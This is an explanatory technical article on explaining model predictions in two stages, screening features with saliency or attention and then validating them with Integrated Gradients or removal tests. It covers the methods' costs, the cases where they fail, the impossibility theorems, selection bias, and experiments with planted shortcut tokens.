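# Screening and then validating input attributions: how two-stage explanations of model predictions work and how well they perform

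## What the two stages are and what each one costs

An input attribution gives each part of a model's input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to a single prediction. These parts are usually called features. A feature can be a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a pixel or region in an image, or a column in a table. Engineers use attributions to debug models, and scientists and auditors use them to check whether a prediction is based on the right evidence.

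Some attribution methods take hundreds of times more computation than others, so people often work in two stages. In the first, called the screen, a method that needs little computation picks out features or examples that look interesting. In the second, called validation, a method with a better reputation tests them. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes from an interpretability research group, advises readers to use saliency or attention for exploration, "then validate with IG" (Integrated Gradients).

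### Five ways to score a word

A sentiment classifier might give the review "The film was not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. The network's input is a row of vectors, one embedding per token. We write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, $x$ for the whole row and $F(x)$ for the output.

Gradient saliency is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to one embedding, at the actual input:

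$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

A large value for "bad" means that a tiny shift in that word's embedding would change the 0.8 probability a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justified the measure by analogy with a linear model, where the weights show directly which pixels matter. A deep network is far from linear, but it is roughly linear very close to any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation. Saliency uses the gradient's size and ignores its sign, so it cannot show whether "bad" pushed the probability up or down.

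Gradient × input keeps the sign:

$$g_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) draws a useful distinction between sensitivity (how much a change in the word would change the output) and saliency (how much the word that is there contributed). By these definitions the plain gradient measures sensitivity, although nearly everybody calls it saliency.

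Attention weights come from inside the model. A transformer layer mixes information between positions, and the weights are the shares in which one position draws on the others. They are never negative and they sum to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}$$

where $a_i$ is a matching score between the two positions. A weight of 0.4 on "bad" means that 40% of one mixture, in one layer, came from the vector at that position. By then, as Bastings and Filippova point out, that vector may already contain information from the other words. A transformer also has many sets of these weights, so anyone who reads them as importance scores has to pick one set or combine several, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the reading is legitimate at all.

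Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method scores each feature by averaging its gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplying that average by how far the feature moved. For an embedding, the score is the sum of these products over the vector's components. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If the classifier returns 0.5 for the baseline and 0.8 for the review, the token scores sum to 0.3.

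Software approximates the IG integral with an average over $m$ points, so the scores can depend on $m$. In the toy model $F = x_1 x_2$, $x_1$ is 1 if "not" is present, $x_2$ is 1 if "bad" is present, and both are 0 at the baseline. The output is 1 only when both words are present. Each derivative at the input is 1, so gradient × input gives each word a score of 1, for a total of 2, even though the output rose by only 1. Along the path from the baseline to the input, each derivative rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate and averages ½, so exact IG gives each word a score of ½. With $m$ equally spaced points ending at the input, the computed score is $(m+1)/(2m)$, which is 1 for one point, 0.6 for five, 0.525 for twenty and 0.51 for fifty. Using one point is equivalent to gradient × input, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also notes.

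At twenty steps the toy total is 1.05, which is 5% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. For a translation model they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library, defaults to 50 steps and an all-zero baseline, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page. It can also return the gap in the sum, which it calls the "convergence delta".

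The choice of baseline is harder to check than the number of steps. For images, the usual baseline is a black image. For text, people use zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens or an average embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a zero vector is not a word, but defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Bau Lab warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

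The last method, the removal test (also known as ablation, erasure or occlusion), needs no calculus:

$$r_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. The test runs the classifier on "The film was bad" and subtracts the result from the output for the full input. "Without" can mean deleting the token, zeroing its embedding or replacing it with a mask, and the three can give different results. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied the test to film reviews, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", had negative scores, which means the model gave the correct label a higher likelihood without them.

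In the toy model, removing either word takes the output from 1 to 0, so each word gets a removal score of 1, whereas IG gave each ½. Both scores are correct because removal measures how much the output drops without a word, while IG splits the credit between the two words. If either word alone had been enough to produce the output of 1, removing one would have changed nothing and both would have had removal scores of 0. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) describes this dependence on how features combine as a common pitfall of scoring by removal.

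### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A heat-map that highlights "not" and "bad" is plausible whether or not it is faithful. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Suppose the classifier had learned that people who write "film" instead of "movie" tend to leave kinder reviews. A faithful attribution would then put weight on "film", and most readers would take it for an error. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar case when they applied IG to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The name "charles" appeared as a trigger for yes/no questions, a result that was useful despite being implausible.

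Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine the reverse case, in which an explanation system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because plausible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights contain no information about what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness.

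Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Both kinds of validation below are proxies.

### From screen to report

1. Choose the output to explain. It has to be a single number, such as the probability of "positive" or the raw class score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score, because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. With a text generator, one also has to say which generated token is under study.
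2. Screen. Compute gradient saliency, gradient × input or attention weights for each example. The gradient of a token is a vector, so this step includes a rule for turning it into one score.
3. Keep the top $k$ features, or keep those examples whose maps meet some criterion. Nothing discarded here gets a second look. A feature that matters to the model but drops out at this point is a missed feature.
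4. Validate what is left.
5. Report the findings along with the choices that produced them, including $k$, the baseline, the number of steps and the meaning of "remove".

Step 4 is ambiguous. The Bau Lab notes recommend validating saliency with IG in one place, but in another they list IG under "reliable attribution" and ablation under "validation". Validating with IG is different from validating with ablation. Running IG after saliency shows whether two formulas agree, both of which use the same model's gradients. If they disagree, there may be no neutral way to decide between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every such method builds in assumptions, such as the choice of reference point or path, and that which of two methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

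An intervention tests an attribution by changing the input and observing how the model's output changes. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues examined an image that the Inception network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The gradient map put most of its weight to the left of the camera and above it. To test whether the network used those regions, they blacked them out and ran the network again. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, which showed that the network did not need the highlighted pixels. Comparing the gradient map with a second attribution map could have shown only that the two maps differed.

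Interventions can also mislead, because a half-blacked-out photograph is unlike anything in the training data and the score may drop for that reason alone. This matters little in the camera case, since the score did not drop. It matters much more when someone offers a large drop as proof that a feature was important.

### The bill for a 500-token input

A forward pass runs the model once and produces an output. A single backward pass then gives the derivative of that output with respect to every input feature, without a separate pass for each one. The comparison of how much compute the two stages need depends on this difference.

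| Method | All 500 tokens | Only the 20 that the screen kept |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward | no saving |
| Gradient saliency, gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | no saving |
| IG with 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Removal, one token at a time | 500 forward | 20 forward |

Removal also needs the model's output for the intact text, which a gradient screen has already computed. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives the same counts in general form, as the number of steps times examples for IG and features times examples for ablation.

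Keeping 20 of the 500 tokens cuts the computation for removal by a factor of 25 but doesn't reduce the computation for IG, because each of IG's 50 gradient passes produces derivatives for all 500 tokens. Interpolating only the 20 chosen tokens and holding the other 480 fixed would still take 50 passes, and it would change the baseline and therefore the meaning of the scores.

There is a consequence here that the standard advice passes over. Bau Lab rate IG "slow" and ablation "very slow", which is right for a long input with no screening. Once a screen has cut the list to 20 tokens, 20 forward runs cost less than 50 forward and 50 backward passes, and the direct intervention becomes the cheaper of the two validators. For a five-word review it was cheaper from the start. (Removing all 20 tokens together takes a single run, though it reveals only what the group is worth.)

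Screening saves computation when it selects which examples get IG. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 reviews and wants to know whether the classifier relies on actors' names. Running IG with 50 steps on every review takes 500,000 gradient passes. A saliency screen takes 10,000, and if it finds a name among the top tokens in 200 reviews, IG on those takes another 10,000. The total is 20,000, or 4% of the passes for IG alone. With $N$ examples, $n$ of them kept by the screen, and $m$ IG steps per example, two stages take fewer passes than IG alone whenever $N + nm < Nm$, or $n/N < 1 - 1/m$. With 50 steps, screening saves passes if it discards more than 2% of the examples. In the auditor's case, however, the other 9,800 reviews never get an IG map, including any in which the name mattered but saliency ranked it too low.

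IG's disadvantage is smaller in clock time than in number of passes, because hardware can process several interpolated inputs together. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports average times per film review on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Attention took 0.31 seconds, saliency and gradient × input each took 0.63, and IG took 6.45, about ten times as long as saliency. ReAGent, which swaps words for plausible alternatives instead of deleting them, took 17.5 seconds. At those rates, running IG on all 10,000 of the auditor's reviews would take about 18 hours, while screening them all and running IG on 200 would take a little over two hours.

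The same timings weaken the case for screening with attention, because it saves only a third of a second per review. Bastings and Filippova had already argued that one extra backward pass takes too little compute to justify using attention weights instead, since those weights reflect only one point in the model's computation.

Some researchers skip the second stage because of the compute it requires. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, a 2026 paper on which steps matter in a model's chain of reasoning, used plain gradients because IG with five integration steps did only marginally better and took substantially more compute. Five steps give only a rough approximation of IG, so the comparison may understate how well it performs.

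### How IG became the confirming method

People first read attention weights as explanations in neural machine translation, where Bahdanau and colleagues showed in 2015 that the weights often matched words with their translations. At about the same time, deep learning researchers began removing parts of the input to explain image networks, and Li and colleagues applied this method to words.

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG in 2016 and 2017, with a list of required properties and proofs that IG has them. They required that a feature that changes the prediction on its own get a nonzero score, and that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. The plain gradient fails the first requirement wherever the output has flattened out near the input (saturation). They also proved that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a path, only IG always gives equal scores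 to interchangeable features with equal values. IG was also easy to adopt because it needs only a loop around an ordinary gradient call.

Sundararajan and colleagues also reported experimental support for IG in their 2016 paper. Blacking out the 5,000 pixels that IG ranked highest (a tenth of the image) lowered the score more than blacking out the plain gradient's top 5,000, on average over 150 images. But they gave such results little weight, and say they turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguished flaws in the attribution method from flaws in the model or side effects of altering the input.

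Later applied work goes beyond this theoretical support and claims that IG is accurate. *LiteInception* (2026), on fault diagnosis in light aircraft, describes IG as the most accurate of four methods in a table of their general characteristics. A review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), calls it a widely recognised benchmark for faithfulness but warns that a poor baseline can distort the result. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) stays closer to what the proofs support. It prefers IG to plain saliency because of completeness, uses 128 steps, and reports an average gap in the sum below 0.01 as a sign of accurate numerical integration. A small gap does show that the integration is accurate, but the gap would be just as small with a badly chosen baseline.

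## What theory says each stage can miss or guarantee

Besides checking the numerical integration, completeness can expose an important feature that the screen threw away. Suppose a model computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.3\,x_2$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The $x_1$ part rises from 0 to 1 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The $x_2$ part is a straight line. The output is 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ and 1.3 at the input $(2, 1)$.

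| Score at (2, 1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| IG | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Removal (set to 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The gradient for $x_1$ is zero because the function is flat at $x_1 = 2$. The slope along IG's path is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an IG score of 1.

A gradient screen that keeps one feature keeps $x_2$. IG then gives $x_2$ a score of 0.3, the same as the screen's, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 0.3. Every check on $x_2$ alone succeeds, even though the screen dropped the feature responsible for 77% of the output. The error shows up only when $x_2$'s score of 0.3 is compared with the total rise of 1.3.

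So users should run IG on all the features and compare the kept features' total score with the full total, which takes no extra passes. Interpolating only $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ at 2 would make the check useless, because the baseline would become $(2, 0)$, where the output is already 1, and $x_2$ would account for all of the remaining 0.3 rise.

A matching total can also mislead. If the model had a third feature that entered as $-(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_3))$, with $x_3 = 2$, its IG score would be −1. This would cancel the score of $x_1$ and reduce the total to 0.3, so $x_2$ would seem to explain the whole total. The individual scores of the discarded features therefore need checking too.

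### Saturation in a real network

The $x_1$ part of this model is an example of saturation from Sundararajan and colleagues. In a Stanford course notebook, Potts (2022) ran that part alone in Captum and got 0 from gradient × input and 1 from IG.

Real image networks saturate in the same way. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and brightened each from black to its normal intensity while recording the Inception network's score for the top label. The score levelled off for every photograph, usually by a fifth of normal brightness. The final step, which converts raw scores into probabilities, could explain only part of this, because the raw scores and the activity in the intermediate layers also flattened.

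One hypothesis is that gradients fall to near zero after the model has learned a feature well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, a gradient screen is especially likely to drop the features the model has learned best.

### What IG's axioms leave open

IG gives $x_1$ its full score in the example because it provably satisfies completeness, which implies that if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature receives the whole change in output. IG also provably gives zero to any feature that the function does not depend on. It is linear as well, so the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

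Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman, originally about sharing the cost of a project among its users. It shows that only methods that accumulate gradients along a path always satisfy these properties and also give the same scores for equivalent networks. Of these methods, only IG also meets the equal-treatment requirement.

But all these properties also hold for a network with random weights. They constrain how the scores relate to a function once someone has chosen a baseline and a path, and different choices can give very different scores.

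In the two-feature model, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ changes the IG score of $x_1$ from 1 to 0. The output at the new baseline is 1, so the rise to explain is 0.3, and the scores sum to 0.3 as they should. If $x_1$ were a table column with a mean of 1, using column means as the baseline would give this result. IG, like the gradient screen, would then attribute nothing to $x_1$.

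Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the effect of the path with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, using a zero baseline. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so IG gives it the entire change of 1. Raising $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second gives all the credit to $x_2$. The Shapley–Shubik method averages over every order of switching features on, and gives each feature ½. All three answers are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring IG's answer to Shapley–Shubik's is "somewhat subjective", and that IG is not the only method that satisfies their axioms if averages over several paths are allowed.

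The path also runs through inputs that the model never saw in training, such as dimmed photographs or vectors halfway between a padding token and "bad". Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to Shapley–Shubik because it mixes parts of the input with parts of the baseline, but the objection also applies to the straight line. Most of the rise in Inception's score usually occurred below a fifth of normal brightness, so most of the total that IG divides among the pixels comes from the network's response to nearly black images. That response may have little to do with why the network labelled the normally lit photograph as it did.

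Sarpong and Commey identify five choices behind attribution methods of this kind: the baseline, the path, how to define a feature's absence, which inputs count as nearby, and what quantity a method conserves as it passes scores back through the network.

### An impossibility theorem

Completeness can even get in the way. Here are three models with a single feature $x$:

- Model A is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat near $x = 2$.
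- Model B is $x/2$, which is rising there.
- Model C is $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3 - x$ afterwards, which is falling there.

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 2$, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. A reader cannot tell from this score alone whether a small increase in $x$ would raise, lower or not change the output.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends to models with many features. They fix an input, a feature and a distance $\delta$, along with two candidate behaviours of the model when that feature moves by up to $\delta$. The output might rise with the feature, for example, or fall. A user applies some rule to the attribution scores to decide between the two. Specificity is the rule's probability of being right about models with one behaviour,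 and sensitivity is its probability of being right about models with the other, each taken over the worst possible model. For any rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip that ignores the scores altogether achieves equality, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem has three main conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get alone. IG qualifies, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features.
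2. The baseline extends outside the range of behaviour in question. For IG's usual single baseline, this means that the baseline value of the feature lies more than $\delta$ from its actual value.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The theorem covers continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem does not apply to features that can only be present or absent.

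For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model in the class that has both. Models can therefore behave differently near the input and have identical scores, as A, B and C do, and no rule that uses only the scores can tell them apart.

The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Later papers have described it too loosely. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG has both.

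The worst case can be common even for very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that, for a baseline in a certain range, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions could predict the effect on the output. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. IG's results changed with the baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to choose the right one in advance without strong knowledge of the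 data and model.

This complicates the usual ranking of the two stages. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient perfectly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods still have no better guarantee than guessing. In the two-feature model, the gradient of 0 for $x_1$ correctly predicts that a small change in $x_1$ would do nothing, and IG's score of 1 correctly describes the rise in output as $x_1$ went from 0 to 2. A study that uses IG to overrule saliency has to state whether it is measuring the effect of a small change in a feature or of the feature's full change from the baseline.

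The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions do recover the behaviour of linear models. For other models, a user can change the feature and run the model repeatedly. If the output can never change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that never raises a false alarm and that detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

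after $n$ runs. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. Varying ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Here a screen helps a great deal: testing 20 kept features one at a time takes only 100 runs, although it can miss effects that appear only when several features change together. The numbers also depend on $L$, which is hard to bound tightly for a deep network.

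### Rankings that change with the training seed

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result for strongly correlated features. No ranking of such features can reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order all at once. They call the last property completeness, but it is unrelated to the IG property of the same name, which concerns the sum of the attributions. If two features are interchangeable, some equally good models rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that reflects the model must change when the model does.

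For example, if a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio is retrained 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs. A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

If the cutoff of a top-$k$ screen falls between two such features, the random seed determines which one is kept. Validation on the same model will not reveal this, because the kept feature does matter to that model. This becomes a problem when researchers then claim that the discarded feature is irrelevant to the task. Caraker and colleagues recommend comparing at least five retrained models to find unstable pairs. Averaging the scores over 25 or more models brings the rate of reversals below 1%, but interchangeable features are then reported as ties.

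### Validation improves precision but cannot recover missed features

Suppose that 10 of the 500 tokens in an input matter to the model, and that a screen keeps 20 tokens, including 6 of those 10. A validator then passes 90% of the tokens that matter and 10% of those that do not. On average, 5.4 important tokens and 1.4 unimportant ones survive. Recall, the share of important tokens that the pipeline finds, is 54%. Precision, the share of reported tokens that are important, is 79%.

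The table compares this pipeline with some alternatives. The wider screen, also hypothetical, keeps 50 tokens and captures 8 of the 10.

| Procedure | True features reported | False features reported | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only, keep 20 | 6 | 14 | 60% | 30% |
| Screen, then validator | 5.4 | 1.4 | 54% | 79% |
| Screen, then perfect validator | 6 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Wider screen (keep 50), then validator | 7.2 | 4.2 | 72% | 63% |
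| Validator on all 500 | 9 | 49 | 90% | 16% |

In this example, validation more than doubles precision and slightly lowers recall. Raising recall above 60% would require a different screen, because even a perfect validator never examines the four true features that the screen missed. In general, the pipeline's recall is the screen's recall multiplied by the share of the remaining true features that the validator passes.

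In the last row, testing 490 irrelevant tokens with a 10% false-positive rate produces 49 false findings, so screening first can improve precision as well as save computation.

Checking whether the screen missed anything requires testing some of what it discarded. A random sample is inefficient when few features matter. A sample of 50 of the 480 discarded tokens would include none of the four missed ones 64% of the time. A quicker test is to blank all the discarded tokens together and run the model once. A large change in output is a reason to look further, although altering the input so heavily might change the output for other reasons. A small change doesn't rule out missed tokens, because opposing effects can cancel.

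### Why two methods can make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the validator rejects 90% of the irrelevant features the screen lets through, which may be too optimistic. The screen selected the 14 false candidates because they had large gradients, so a validator that uses gradients of the same model may also score them highly. If it passes half of them, 7 false features survive and precision falls from 79% to 44%.

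Gradient × input and IG can also agree for purely arithmetic reasons. With a zero baseline, the two scores are equal for any feature whose gradient is constant along the path, such as $x_2$ in the first example, so computing IG adds no evidence about that feature. Both methods give zero to a black pixel when black is the baseline, since both multiply by the pixel's value. If a network recognises a tumour by its black pixels, neither method will attribute any of the prediction to them, and the IG scores will still have the right sum.

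Hard thresholds are another problem for both saliency and IG. If a model outputs 1 when $x > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. Saliency and a numerical approximation of IG will generally both return zero, even though changing $x$ from 1 to 0 changes the output by 1. The completeness check does catch this error, because the scores sum to 0 instead of 1. The completeness guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires a continuous function.

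Using a removal test as the validator avoids these particular failures, but it can still make the same mistake as the screen. For example, with $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, either feature alone is enough for the full output of 1. One-at-a-time removal misses both features because removing either one leaves the output unchanged, and saliency misses them because the function is flat at that point and its gradients are zero. IG with a zero baseline gives each feature ½, but a study would have to remove the features together to confirm that they matter.

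### Testing features on the data that selected them

For one prediction of a fixed model, these scores involve no sampling error. Deleting "bad" from the same review always lowers the output by the same amount. Sampling error arises when a study makes a claim about more than one prediction. Suppose an auditor computes the average saliency of 500 words over 200 reviews, picks the highest-scoring words, and then measures the average effect of removing them from the same 200 reviews. Some of those words will have scored high partly because of which reviews were in the sample, and measuring their effect on the same reviews can exaggerate their importance again.

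Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a simple version in which several candidates each have a noisy measurement and the researcher reports the highest. The usual 90% confidence interval for the selected candidate should contain its true value in 90% of datasets. It did so in less than 1% when the candidates did not truly differ, in 78% when they differed moderately and in 89% when they differed greatly. The bias is therefore worst when a screen has selected only noise.

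The simplest remedy is to screen on some examples and validate on others. An auditor with 10,000 reviews has plenty to split. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports the benefit of separate data in a related problem, where a model's predictions are used to get more out of a small labelled sample. Using the same data to train the model and to draw the conclusions cut the coverage of 90% intervals to as little as 47%. With separate data, it stayed close to 90%.

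Validating on held-out examples still requires a correction for multiple tests. If the screen keeps 20 of 500 candidate features, none of the 20 has an effect, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25%. If the auditor reuses the screening examples for validation, the divisor has to be 500, because any of the candidates could have been kept. The threshold is then 0.01%.

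Even this stricter correction guarantees the error rate only on average over all possible selections. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case in which one candidate was truly better than the rest. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate won.

A single brain scan can't be split into one half for selecting a region and another for testing it. Selective inference instead compares the observed result only with results from hypothetical data that would have led to the same selection. Miwa, Le Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied it to image regions highlighted by a saliency method called CAM. They compare the average pixel value in the region with the average in the same region of a healthy person's scan, and assume that both scans contain normally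 distributed noise of known variance.

The method varies the data along a line on which only the difference between the two averages changes, and finds every stretch of that line where the network would still highlight the same region. It can find these stretches exactly for networks made of piecewise linear operations. It then computes the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to these stretches.

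On a scan without a tumour, an ordinary test gave the highlighted region a p-value of 0.00, a false positive, while the selective test gave 0.43. Both tests gave 0.00 on a scan with a tumour. In simulations on pure noise, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, while the selective test and the Bonferroni correction both kept the false positive rate within the 5% limit. But the Bonferroni correction accounts for every region the network might have highlighted, $2^n$ of them in an image of $n$ pixels, and it detected the fewest real differences.

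*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) does the same for attention maps, comparing pixels inside the high-attention region with those outside it. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so the method searches for the relevant intervals on a fine grid. On one tumour-free scan, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective p-value was 0.801. A permutation test, which people often use when they doubt a standard test's assumptions, also failed to control false positives. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) extends the approach to networks that take graphs as input.

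These p-values concern whether pixel values in the highlighted region differ from those in a healthy scan or the rest of the image, so they do not measure faithfulness. A network could rely heavily on a region whose average brightness is normal, and a region could be abnormal without having influenced the prediction. Determining what the network relied on still requires an intervention.

Selection bias has affected at least one published method that screens features with attributions. According to *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026), Kim and colleagues selected features with SHAP and then ran statistical tests on a simpler linear model. Their original version treated the selected set as if it had been fixed in advance. The revised version reports uncertainty, but without a guarantee that accounts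 for the selection.

Shida and colleagues offer an exact test for features chosen by a related Shapley score, again assuming normal noise of known variance. The test checks whether a selected feature helps predict the outcome, alone or in combination with the other selected features. It gives no p-value for features outside the top $k$.

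## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Theory shows that both stages can fail, but not how often they do in trained networks. To find out, researchers build a dataset or a model so that they know in advance which features the model relies on, and then count how often each attribution method ranks those features highest.

In many of these experiments, researchers plant a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Examples include a made-up word in a film review and a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Sarpong and Commey note that planted shortcuts provide a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on. Human annotations can't provide this because they measure how plausible an explanation seems to people.

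### Made-up words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) compared gradient screens directly with IG. They enlarged three English datasets (single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity) by 20% each, adding examples in which artificial tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token, #0 or #1, gave the label. In a harder version, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In a third, the label depended on which of #0 and #1 came first.

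They trained two kinds of network on each mixed dataset, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that reads words in sequence). Both learned the shortcuts, reaching at least 99.7% accuracy on test examples that each contained one. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on the same examples, so the ordinary words did not help predict those labels.

The table gives precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. Precision is computed on the top token for one-token shortcuts and on the top two for the others. Each entry is the average over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with the range in brackets. LIME, included for comparison, masks random words in up to thousands of copies of the text and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

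| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) |
| IG, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) |

On BERT, validating saliency with IG would have made the results worse. Saliency ranked nearly all the shortcut tokens at the top, while IG often ranked other words above them, even with its best baseline. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference to IG with that baseline, so poor numerical integration was not the cause.

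IG did better than saliency on the LSTM. Saliency scored about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts, so it found one token of the pair on average. In the toxicity data, finding both tokens of the context shortcut meant going an average of 26 tokens down the saliency ranking, so a screen that kept the top 20 would often have dropped one of them. IG with a zero baseline had a precision of 0.95 on the same task. It would have found most of the tokens that saliency missed, but only if the user kept IG's scores for the whole comment and not just for the screened tokens.

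Gradient × input and zero-baseline IG had the same precision on BERT in all nine settings, and that precision was usually low, so using one to validate the other would have gained nothing.

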